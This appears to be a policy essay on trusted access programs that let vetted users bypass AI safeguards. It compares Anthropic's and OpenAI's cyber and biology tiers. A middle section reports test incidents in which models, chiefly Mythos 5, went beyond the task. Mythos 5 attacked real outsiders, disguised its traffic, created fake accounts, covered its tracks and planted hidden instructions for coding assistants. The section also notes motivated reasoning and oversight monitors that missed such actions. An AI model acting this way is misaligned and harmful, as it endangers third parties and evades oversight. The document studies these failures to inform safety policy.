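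The categories have to be narrow for this to work. Existing rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, but growing a dangerous pathogen involves separate kinds of knowledge about obtaining, cultivating and purifying it, and about running the equipment. Experts would rate each of these by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lists the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves. Wybitul admits that some dangerous work may consist entirely of steps that honest researchers also need.

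Existing classifiers could do the sorting, but they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul suggests storing each category of knowledge in a separate module inside the model. The system would detect when a module switched on and check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module from switching on would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Nobody had built this when Wybitul proposed it, and it depends on training methods that can confine knowledge to one part of a network.

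Wybitul claims that exempting verified users from a block can't leave people whose requests are already refused worse off, since they can accept the refusal as before or get verified. That is true if the developer keeps blocking the same requests. But exemptions also give the developer less reason to limit blocking, because its most valuable customers can get around the block and stop complaining about it. The developer may then block more than it otherwise would, which would hurt people who can't get verified.

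The other claim is that verification would be a small burden even if the developer required it for every question about pathogens. Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for biological keywords and found that about 0.85% matched. This probably overstates the share about pathogens, since the keywords included "neuro" and words beginning with "cell". But the sample covered only the free and Pro versions of the app, so it left out companies that use the model through the API. The burden could also be uneven, since a rule that affects 0.85% of all conversations could affect nearly every conversation a working microbiologist has.

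### Who gets through, and who is kept out

A malicious insider can pass vetting without faking anything. A disgruntled employee of a power company has a real identity, a real employer and, for some targets, real authorization. Outsiders can get the same advantages by taking over an employee's account. Helton describes how attackers broke into the software company Context.ai in April, used it to reach the Google account of an employee at the web hosting company Vercel, and moved from there into Vercel's production systems. People may have gained unauthorized access to Mythos in a similar way. An incident summary, *Anthropic Mythos AI Triggers Banking & Security Alarms*, lists reports of access through a contractor and a vendor's preview environment. Anthropic was investigating those reports.

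Supporters of vetting can reply that insiders are a small share of attackers, and that the rule never required p to be zero. That is a good reply when H is moderate, but when H is very large, the harm from the few who get through outweighs everything else in the calculation. The developer therefore has to limit what a verified account can do. It can keep monitoring the account, require a physical security key at login, and lift only the blocks that the customer's work requires. For example, a bank's security team doesn't need advice on growing viruses, so the developer can keep that block in place however trustworthy the team is.

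State-backed institutions are harder to vet. A government laboratory can describe itself accurately in its application, employ staff with excellent credentials, and still work on weapons. In this group, malicious requesters may be just as likely as legitimate ones to have real affiliations and competence, so checking for these may not change p. Approved access may add less to what a capable state can do, since it has other options, such as stealing the model's weights. But theft is difficult and risky, and a developer shouldn't make it unnecessary. A developer could exclude institutions in certain countries, but that would also exclude their honest scientists, and I don't see a way around this tradeoff. For the most dangerous work, a developer should at least require evidence about the particular project rather than rely on the institution's reputation.

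Vetting also keeps out people who have done nothing wrong but lack the required credentials. Many countries have no equivalent of an American or European biosafety certificate. Independent security researchers may have no employer to vouch for them. Two of the three access tiers that Anthropic introduced in October are open only to organizations (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders*, 2026). Wybitul recommends working with regional authorities and approving people by hand until better credentials exist. A record of responsibly reported software flaws could also replace an employer's endorsement, since it is public and takes years to build.

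The decision rule alone will not reveal this problem. Suppose that in the example only half of legitimate requesters can pass the check, while 1% of malicious ones still do. Then p is about 1 in 50,000, which is well below the limit, so the developer should answer those who pass. That decision is correct for them, but the rule does not count the legitimate requesters who were turned away, who are disproportionately freelancers, students and people in poorer countries. A developer should therefore track how many legitimate requesters fail and who they are, as well as how many malicious ones pass.

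### Privacy and open tools

Tying requests to legal identities creates a record of who asked about what. Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks, and suggests clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its models without exposing individual conversations. These measures would protect most users most of the time. But a summary of general patterns can't identify the one verified customer who is preparing an attack, so a person or an automated system has to check individual records for misuse. Security firms face a further risk, because a log of the unrepaired flaws in their clients' networks would be very useful to a thief. These risks are easier to justify if the developer keeps the logs briefly, stores identity documents separately from requests, and requires verification only where it would otherwise refuse.

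Many security professionals object to restricting access to trusted people at all. Their field has a long tradition of publishing its tools. Anyone can download Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, and both defenders and criminals do. Defenders have generally judged that they gain more from sharing than they lose, partly because attackers share tools among themselves anyway.

The decision rule supports this tradition for the tools it developed around. If an attacker can get the same help from a free download, H is close to zero and the developer should answer everyone. In the example, answering everyone without a check would be right only if H fell from 10,000 to below about 1,000. A model that finds and exploits previously unknown flaws is different, because defenders have no patch to install and no public exploit to study. The case for vetting is therefore strongest for capabilities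 that only the newest models have.

### A trusted user does not make the model safe

These objections all concern the person asking. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. Vetting users addresses only misuse. A test in July 2026 showed what can go wrong when a trustworthy person uses an untrustworthy model.

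The tester was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers switch off their cyber classifiers for AISI so that it can measure what their models can do, and few requesters, if any, have better credentials. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

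*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the worst case began. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It looked there for a project that the machine might be downloading and chose one whose developers had no connection with the test. It got past GitHub's sign-up checks by disguising where its traffic came from, then submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer objected, it created fake accounts to vouch for the code. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

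The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI concedes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It discovered the activity on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, when its general security monitoring flagged the disguised traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

AISI's setup contributed to this behavior. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

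### Whether better instructions would have helped

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had been mistaken, a careful user could have prevented the attack by correcting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to its summary of its own progress, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue from the edited summary or asked it about the situation.

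After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25. An explicit prohibition worked much better than information about who would get hurt, but a user could not have relied on it.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. A year earlier, Shah and colleagues had described a hypothetical example of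 motivated reasoning in which developers reward a stock-trading system for profits and penalize it only when they catch it cheating. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate.

Anthropic's replays suggest that evidence of real people has more effect before an attack starts than after. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when a warning about real people was inserted beforehand. Once the attack was underway, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum". It may also explain why AISI's edits had so little effect, since the model in those replays had already chosen its plan.

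To find out whether the behavior was limited to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did it. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging, but those models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect it. Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it concluded that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might act differently on a real network.

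### What this means for lifting safeguards

A classifier that blocks exploits stops a malicious user who asks for one, and it can also stop a model that starts to write one unasked. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic says the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged what Mythos 5 did. If so, a developer that lifts the block for a trusted user removes both protections, even though it has evidence only that the user is safe.

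The decision rule can include this. Let q be the chance that the model itself does something harmful outside the user's instructions, and A the average damage when it does. The developer should answer only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H + q × A

Vetting lowers p but doesn't change q. With the better check from the earlier example, the left side minus p × H is about 0.89. If A is 1,000 (also an invented figure), q has to be below about 1 in 1,100 for the inequality to hold. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one in five of AISI's runs. Those tasks were unusually difficult and the model had open internet access, so the rate in ordinary defensive work is surely much lower, but nobody has shown that it is below 1 in 1,100. Trusted users may even face a higher q than the public, because they give the model the long, difficult, offensive tasks on which it is most likely to misbehave.

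AISI cautions that the configuration it tested is not on sale and that it has no clear evidence of similar behavior outside testing. But it also warns that capable agents in "privileged-access" settings could cause harm even when nobody intends misuse. The situation is fairly similar to a trusted access program, since Anthropic's first Mythos 5 customers also worked without the cyber blocks.

At least one experienced tester besides AISI has also lost control of a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one case, Kumari reports, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Security scanners installed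 the package, which exposed credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

I think these incidents call for containment and are no argument against vetting, but the need for containment changes what a developer should ask of the people it vets. A customer who wants the cyber blocks lifted should have to show where the model will run, which addresses it can reach, who can stop it, and how quickly they would notice a problem. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Reviewing actions afterwards is a weaker substitute. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own analysis, its offline monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

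A developer can't infer any of this from a customer's reputation. AISI had the expertise to contain Mythos 5 and already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It left internet access open in this one because that had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not reconsider the decision quickly enough as the models improved.

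## How do today's trusted access programs decide?

Anthropic and OpenAI began by choosing trusted users one at a time. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it exempted some customers from the new biology classifiers. Staff vetted these customers by hand, checking each organization's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies, and information security.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, along with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company wanted to refuse fewer dual-use requests from defenders by checking who was asking. Teams that wanted even more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only program.

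Anthropic itself picked the partners for Project Glasswing in April. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026), and Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. Starting with a short list of large companies is sensible because their software runs on so many machines, but such a list leaves out nearly everyone else who defends a network.

Anthropic widened access again in August. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) lists a larger verification program, $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers who fix vulnerabilities, and security partners' products that use Mythos 5. On October 6, Anthropic opened applications for the Mythos models themselves. Like OpenAI, it now has to judge applicants it has never dealt with.

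### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Before October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In one approval from that period, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a customer that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work by default on one account.

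The program now has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, describes in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
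| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the same models, up to Mythos 5.2, but the classifiers allow different work in each tier. A customer who got the September approval could do basic penetration testing with Opus 5, but needs Red Team Access to do it with Opus 5.5 or Mythos.

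Defense Access is mainly an identity check. The applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must be able to attest that staff log in with a second proof of identity and that it replaces its API keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require a phishing-resistant login method and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

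For Red Team Access, the organization must also attest that it uses company accounts and devices, runs background checks, and controls outbound network traffic. The network controls, which Defense Access does not require, protect against thieves and also limit which outside systems a model can reach. The lack of such controls let Mythos 5 attack strangers during the British test in July.

Red Team applicants then have to show that offensive work is their job. An in-house team needs evidence of its employer's security program, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply certifications, published work or a redacted test report. For a testing firm, one strong credential can be enough, such as a recognized accreditation,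 full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent CVE credit (public acknowledgment that the firm found a particular flaw). Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with whoever issued it, and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Running a power company isn't enough to qualify, because most people who defend critical systems need only the first tier.

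The limits on users reduce the chance that an approved organization gives access to someone malicious. If 1 in 1,000 people with access would misuse it, a team of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one such person, a team of 75 about 7%, and a company that gives 1,000 people Defense Access about 63%. Anthropic advises customers to give access only to people who do security-related work. But on its Team plan, customers can't restrict access, so approval also covers users who do other work, such as accounting.

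Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything that causes physical damage. Anthropic also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose, but this won't stop criminals who hide their purpose.

Customers in the program must normally let Anthropic retain their traffic so it can look for misuse. Organizations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for work on their own systems. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet let Anthropic's staff review exchanges that the automated monitoring flags, so for now the only Bedrock customers who can join are those whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain. Anthropic is developing a way for customers to hold the monitoring data themselves, which should remove this restriction.

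Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw approved access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), which applies to every customer, lets the company limit or suspend an account over a suspected violation.

In the program, Google sells access to Claude through its cloud, but Anthropic decides which customers to trust. A customer of Google Cloud's Agent Platform links its Google project and then applies to Anthropic. After approval, the customer accepts a safety addendum and turns on data sharing with Anthropic for each model.

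### OpenAI's two tiers

Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. Its tiers are named after the security profession's blue teams, which defend systems, and red teams, which attack them with permission. Daybreak Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, while Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only businesses can apply for Red through the normal process. Governments have their own form.

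A table OpenAI publishes for customers shows that approval for a tier does not unlock every model. "Reduced" here means that the model refuses less cybersecurity work.

| Models | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the user's organization has Red approval | Reduced |
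| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with a separate approval |

OpenAI requires more trust for access to stronger models. An individual approved for Blue can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but gets the same refusals as the public from GPT-6.2 Sol. The rule for Astra, the model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, is in between. A Blue user can get fewer refusals from Astra only inside an organization that OpenAI has approved for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which helped develop hundreds of Linux exploits, requires separate approval.

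Capability only partly determines which tier a model requires. GPT-5.6 Cyber is older than GPT-6 Sol but requires the higher tier, presumably because OpenAI specialized it for security work. The requirements also relax over time. OpenAI is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users, which fits the earlier argument that a block should loosen as comparable help becomes available elsewhere.

A freelance malware analyst whom Anthropic approves for Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest cyber model, for that work. At OpenAI, the same analyst would have to use an older or smaller model, or accept the ordinary safeguards on the newest ones. OpenAI's rule is safer if its classifiers can't reliably tell malware analysis from malware writing, because a classifier's mistake would expose a weaker model. Anthropic's rule is more useful to defenders, but it relies more on classifiers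 to keep each customer to the approved kind of work.

OpenAI is stricter about individuals' accounts. Someone applying alone needs a paid plan, an identity check, and a physical security key that plugs into a computer or connects to it wirelessly. A passkey saved on a phone does not count because the credential must be impossible to copy off the device. OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it. Users who turn these protections off can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. People in some regions can't qualify at all because Daybreak is unavailable there.

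Daybreak is off by default even after approval. An administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then switches it on before making a request. The usual safeguards therefore still apply to ordinary programming. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also send requests from an approved internet address. This requirement makes a stolen key less useful, but it doesn't limit what the model can reach while it works.

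Approval for Daybreak does not change a customer's data retention settings or grant zero data retention. An organization that already has zero data retention must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Biology is mostly for institutions

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2. In its announcements, Anthropic explains what the program unlocks much better than how it chooses participants.

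Before then, affiliation alone didn't exempt a biologist from the classifiers. In August, Anthropic introduced a discounted plan for labs, for which it verified that the applicant was a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a lab, at an academic or nonprofit institution. Fable's biology classifiers still sent these labs' research questions to an Opus model.

OpenAI offers several routes to trusted access. For its mainline models, it asks biology researchers for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organization, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Customers can use the program only for the activities in their approved application, which may include vaccine development, genomics and biosafety research.

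The form also covers malicious insiders, whom an identity check can't catch. Among other things, the applicant declares that the organization has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, and false information on the form counts as a material breach of contract.

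A separate program covers select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use, then allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weaponization.

OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model introduced in April. OpenAI's application page, *Request access*, puts beneficial use first among the principles for judging applicants and says the release is limited. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes one route for approved users at organizations with business agreements and another for labs at US universities. A third route is for biodefense. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays the access costs for selected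 developers and government partners working on things like early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

OpenAI grants trusted access in biology only through organizations, whereas its cyber program accepts individuals at the lower tier. The larger possible harm in biology is a good reason for this, but belonging to an institution is limited evidence of good intent. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic described blocking accounts whose work could support biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* says that the people in the report's five case studies were working scientists, and that Anthropic could not be sure whether they intended harm. One wanted help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Another, outside the United States, was studying how bird flu adapts to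 mammals.

Nothing in the report indicates that these scientists were in a trusted access program. But they might all have passed a check of identity, employer and training, since their careers were apparently real. The suspicious part was that they had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. These cases support the earlier point that reviewers need evidence about the particular project.

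### A three-person firm applies

A hypothetical penetration testing firm has three employees. It registered two years ago, has a website describing its services, and tests the networks of local clinics. Two employees hold a recognized certificate in offensive security. The firm has no accreditation, and nobody has credited it with finding a security flaw.

The firm needs Anthropic's Red Team Access, since Defense Access doesn't cover penetration tests. The inexpensive Team plan is eligible only for Defense Access, so the firm opens an API account. One founder applies for the company, shows a passport and enters the company's registration number.

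Anthropic requires small firms without the usual credentials to meet all of the following conditions. The business must be at least a year old and have public information about its testing services. At least two of its testers must hold certificates, and this firm has exactly two who do. It must also provide a client reference, a redacted contract or a redacted test report from the past year. If one of the certified testers left, a single CVE credit could replace all of these conditions.

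The founders then attest to the security controls, some of which are awkward for a company this small. Background checks mean little when the founders order them on themselves, and a firm that uses personal laptops has to buy company laptops or be refused access.

If all goes well, the firm could get Defense Access within days and Red Team Access after two weeks or more. But that approval covers only security work on its own systems, and the firm's business is testing other people's. For client work, it has to apply again to offer a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and the clinics receive only finished reports that the staff have reviewed. The second application takes about another week to review. If the firm starts on a client's network before it is approved, Anthropic can remove it from the program. The exemption from data retention covers internal use only, so the firm should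 tell its clients that Anthropic may hold records of their unrepaired flaws.

OpenAI's process has fewer written requirements for the firm but leaves more uncertain. Each employee could apply for Blue with a security key, but Blue is for defensive work and reduces refusals only from models such as GPT-6 Sol. For Red, an administrator applies on behalf of the company, and OpenAI may ask about the firm, its security skills and the work it plans to do. The help pages do not specify which credentials are enough, set no separate standard for small firms and give no target time for a decision.

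The rules on client work are also harder to interpret. OpenAI allows customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, which a penetration testing contract provides. But it limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to outside customers or "customer-facing workflows". OpenAI has a partner program for those uses. The most natural reading is that the firm may test a clinic's network itself but may not give the clinic access to the model. The firm could lose its approval if that reading is wrong, so it should get OpenAI to confirm it before starting.

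Both programs could plausibly admit this firm, which is good because small clinics tend to hire small firms. Anthropic's process is slower and requires more paperwork, but the firm can tell in advance whether it is likely to qualify.

### Which kinds of trust they check

The table compares three of the programs on the six components of trust from the previous section. It leaves out Anthropic's biology program, whose criteria are less clear.

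| Component | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, cyber | OpenAI, biology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Identity check for individuals, separate intake for organizations | Verifiable identity |
| Affiliation | Business registration | Information about the organization | Verifiable affiliation and authority to apply |
| Competence | Certificates, credits or past work, from Red Team up | May ask about security capabilities | Purpose must fit the institution's mission |
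| Authorization for the target | In-house teams confirm it, Specialized applicants must show it | Customer agrees to test only with permission | Customer agrees to do only authorized research |
| Account security | Mostly attested, partly enforced by settings | Security key that OpenAI checks, for individuals | Customer declares insider-risk controls |
| Past conduct | Retained traffic, in most cases | Policy enforcement after approval | 24-hour notice of misuse, continuing requests for documents |

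The programs focus most on identity and affiliation, probably because these are the easiest to check. They focus least on whether the customer has permission to test the target, even though that permission separates a penetration test from a crime. Apart from the Specialized tier, the cyber programs mostly rely on customers' assurances that they have it. The contract that a small firm shows Anthropic proves that one client once hired it, but not that the firm has permission to attack the network it targets next month.

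Checking every job by hand would be slow, but a developer could use the code check that certificate companies use for websites. The reduced safeguards would then apply only to work on a server where the clinic had placed the code. This would cover a lot of routine work, but it wouldn't suit assignments where the client wants to test whether its staff notice an attack.

Competence is fairly easy to prove. A testing firm may qualify for Red Team Access with one recent CVE credit, and an AI model can help it earn one. Fable has been allowed to look for vulnerabilities since September. A patient criminal could register a company, use the public model to find a minor flaw in a neglected program, report it, and apply with the credit. Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who has a credit, so its reviewers may catch such a case. But a single credit is much weaker evidence of competence than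 a record of reports over several years, and it will get weaker as models improve.

Self-attestation can even increase the share of approved applicants who are malicious. Suppose that 60% of honest small firms have all the required controls and the other 40% admit that they don't, while every malicious applicant claims to have them. Requiring the claim then removes 40% of the honest firms and none of the malicious applicants, so the odds that an approved applicant is malicious rise by two-thirds. The requirement may still be worthwhile, because the controls protect honest firms from thieves and limit what a misbehaving model can reach, but claiming to have them shouldn't count as evidence of good intentions.

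A false statement does put a customer's assets at risk. Under OpenAI's biology terms, customers other than some government bodies must cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if they break the rules. A university would take that seriously, but a shell company with no assets would not.

The best checks are those the developer's own systems carry out. OpenAI can verify a security key's model through signed information from the key. Anthropic's API console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, and if an organization exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The developers could extend this approach to outbound network controls by testing from inside the customer's environment whether the model can reach an address it shouldn't. After what happened in July, running that test would be a better use of a reviewer's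 time than reviewing another certificate.

### Refusals, mistakes and abuse

Neither cyber program's guide describes a formal appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends that they provide stronger evidence. It also gives applicants who miss a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for. OpenAI sometimes lets applicants retry verification, but its support staff can't overturn a denial or explain the checks behind it.

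Developers have a good reason to keep some of those details secret, since a fraudster could use a full explanation to fix a failed application. But an honest applicant who failed because a registry misspelled the company's name also needs to know what went wrong. Developers could name the requirement an applicant missed without revealing how they tested it.

Repeated applications are also a risk. If one forged application had a 10% chance of success and each attempt were independent, someone who submitted ten would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Reviewers can prevent this by recognizing reused documents, faces and addresses, but only if they compare each new application with those they have already rejected.

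OpenAI has disclosed at least one mistake, a technical fault in its verification process. OpenAI removed the affected users' access to Daybreak Blue and apologized for the disruption. They had to verify again and reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI's notice does not give the number of accounts affected or explain the fault. Because OpenAI responded by removing access, the fault may have let people through without a proper check, in which case the harm could have gone beyond inconvenience.

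Approvals are easier to find than rejections because companies like to announce them. In August, Lagonsin (2026) covered one such announcement in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*. ArmorCode, a security company, wanted to use Claude to examine whether flaws were exploitable. We can't calculate an approval rate from a handful of successful applicants. A high rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since it could mean that reviewers are lax or that few unsuitable people apply.

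The evidence of abuse is also anecdotal. Helton's ransomware, produced under the old program, was a deliberate test by a security professional, and Anthropic has since divided the program into tiers. The reports of unauthorized access to Mythos through a contractor and a vendor are more worrying for the current programs, because vetting can't stop someone who never applied. The outcome then depends on the customer's account security and on how quickly someone reads the logs.

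## Should the developer or the government decide?

Arguments about who should control access to dangerous models often run three decisions together:

1. Are a model's safeguards good enough for release?
2. Which safeguards may a developer lift at all, and for what kind of work?
3. Who may have them lifted?

A person could sensibly want a government to confirm that Fable 5 was safe to release, a public rule on whether any company may use AI to attack a power grid, and Anthropic to check whether a particular applicant is a real penetration testing firm. The case for government control is strongest for release, because a mistake there exposes everyone to the model at once, and weakest for choosing individual customers, where a mistake lets in only one. Yet the US government has put much of its effort into choosing customers.

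### What developers know

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else. It can test the model without safeguards, search stored traffic for misuse, and see which blocks get in the way of legitimate work. It can also act quickly on what it finds. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch. Speed matters even more after a universal jailbreak leaks, because the risk stays high until the developer blocks the jailbreak. If developers needed approval for every new classifier, a fix that takes days could easily take months.

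This is a good reason to let developers run their classifiers from day to day, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a release is safe, because outsiders can learn a lot about a model if they get enough access. The UK AI Security Institute has had more success against safeguards than the private testers developers hire. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes frequent technical discussions with both governments' testers and daily contact at critical times.

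Knowing the model helps a developer less with choosing customers. Having trained Mythos doesn't help Anthropic find out whether a foreign consulting firm is a front for an intelligence service. But a developer has one kind of evidence that nobody else has, the record of what a customer has already asked its models to do.

### The developer as seller

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the two companies as a new center of power in the security industry. Security companies had competed for decades on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the best models, and the developers decide who gets it. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the developers make money from their models' hacking abilities while keeping those abilities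 away from criminals.

The first 50 or so Glasswing partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that several partners found bugs more than ten times as fast with Mythos Preview. Smaller rivals without the model had to compete with companies that had it. Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organizations it added in June, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had favored the most important defenders or its best customers.

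Anthropic also competes with some of its applicants, since it sells Claude Security. A security company that wants to build a product on the less restricted models has to register the product with Anthropic and explain what it does, who uses it and how. The company can't yet offer a product that lets its customers prompt the model. Both rules have good safety reasons, because a product that passed on prompts from anybody would make the vetting pointless. But the rules also mean Anthropic learns about its rivals' products and decides whether they can be sold. There is no public evidence that it has rejected a competitor for commercial reasons, but a competitor that suspected this would have trouble proving it, because neither developer describes an appeal to anyone outside the company.

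Commercial pressure can make a developer careful, as David Sacks, the adviser who defended the June suspension, argued in a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He said Anthropic and OpenAI would face enormous product liability if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish companies whose models behave unpredictably. He concluded that the companies have enough reason to be careful without needing a regulator's approval.

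Liability can work well for moderate harms, but it works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a court valued each life at $10 million, damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay. Victims would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker, which could be impossible if the attacker used several. Liability therefore gives developers the least incentive to be careful about the disasters that justify the strictest blocks.

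### What a government could add

A government may know that a respectable-looking applicant works for a foreign military, or that the police are investigating its founder. Developers have no lawful way to get most of this information. It would be most useful for screening state-backed institutions, which easily pass ordinary checks of identity and affiliation. The government could give the developer only a yes or no, without revealing its sources. But the applicant would then have no way to correct a mistake, so such a check is easier to justify for a small number of very dangerous capabilities than for every security analyst who wants fewer refusals.

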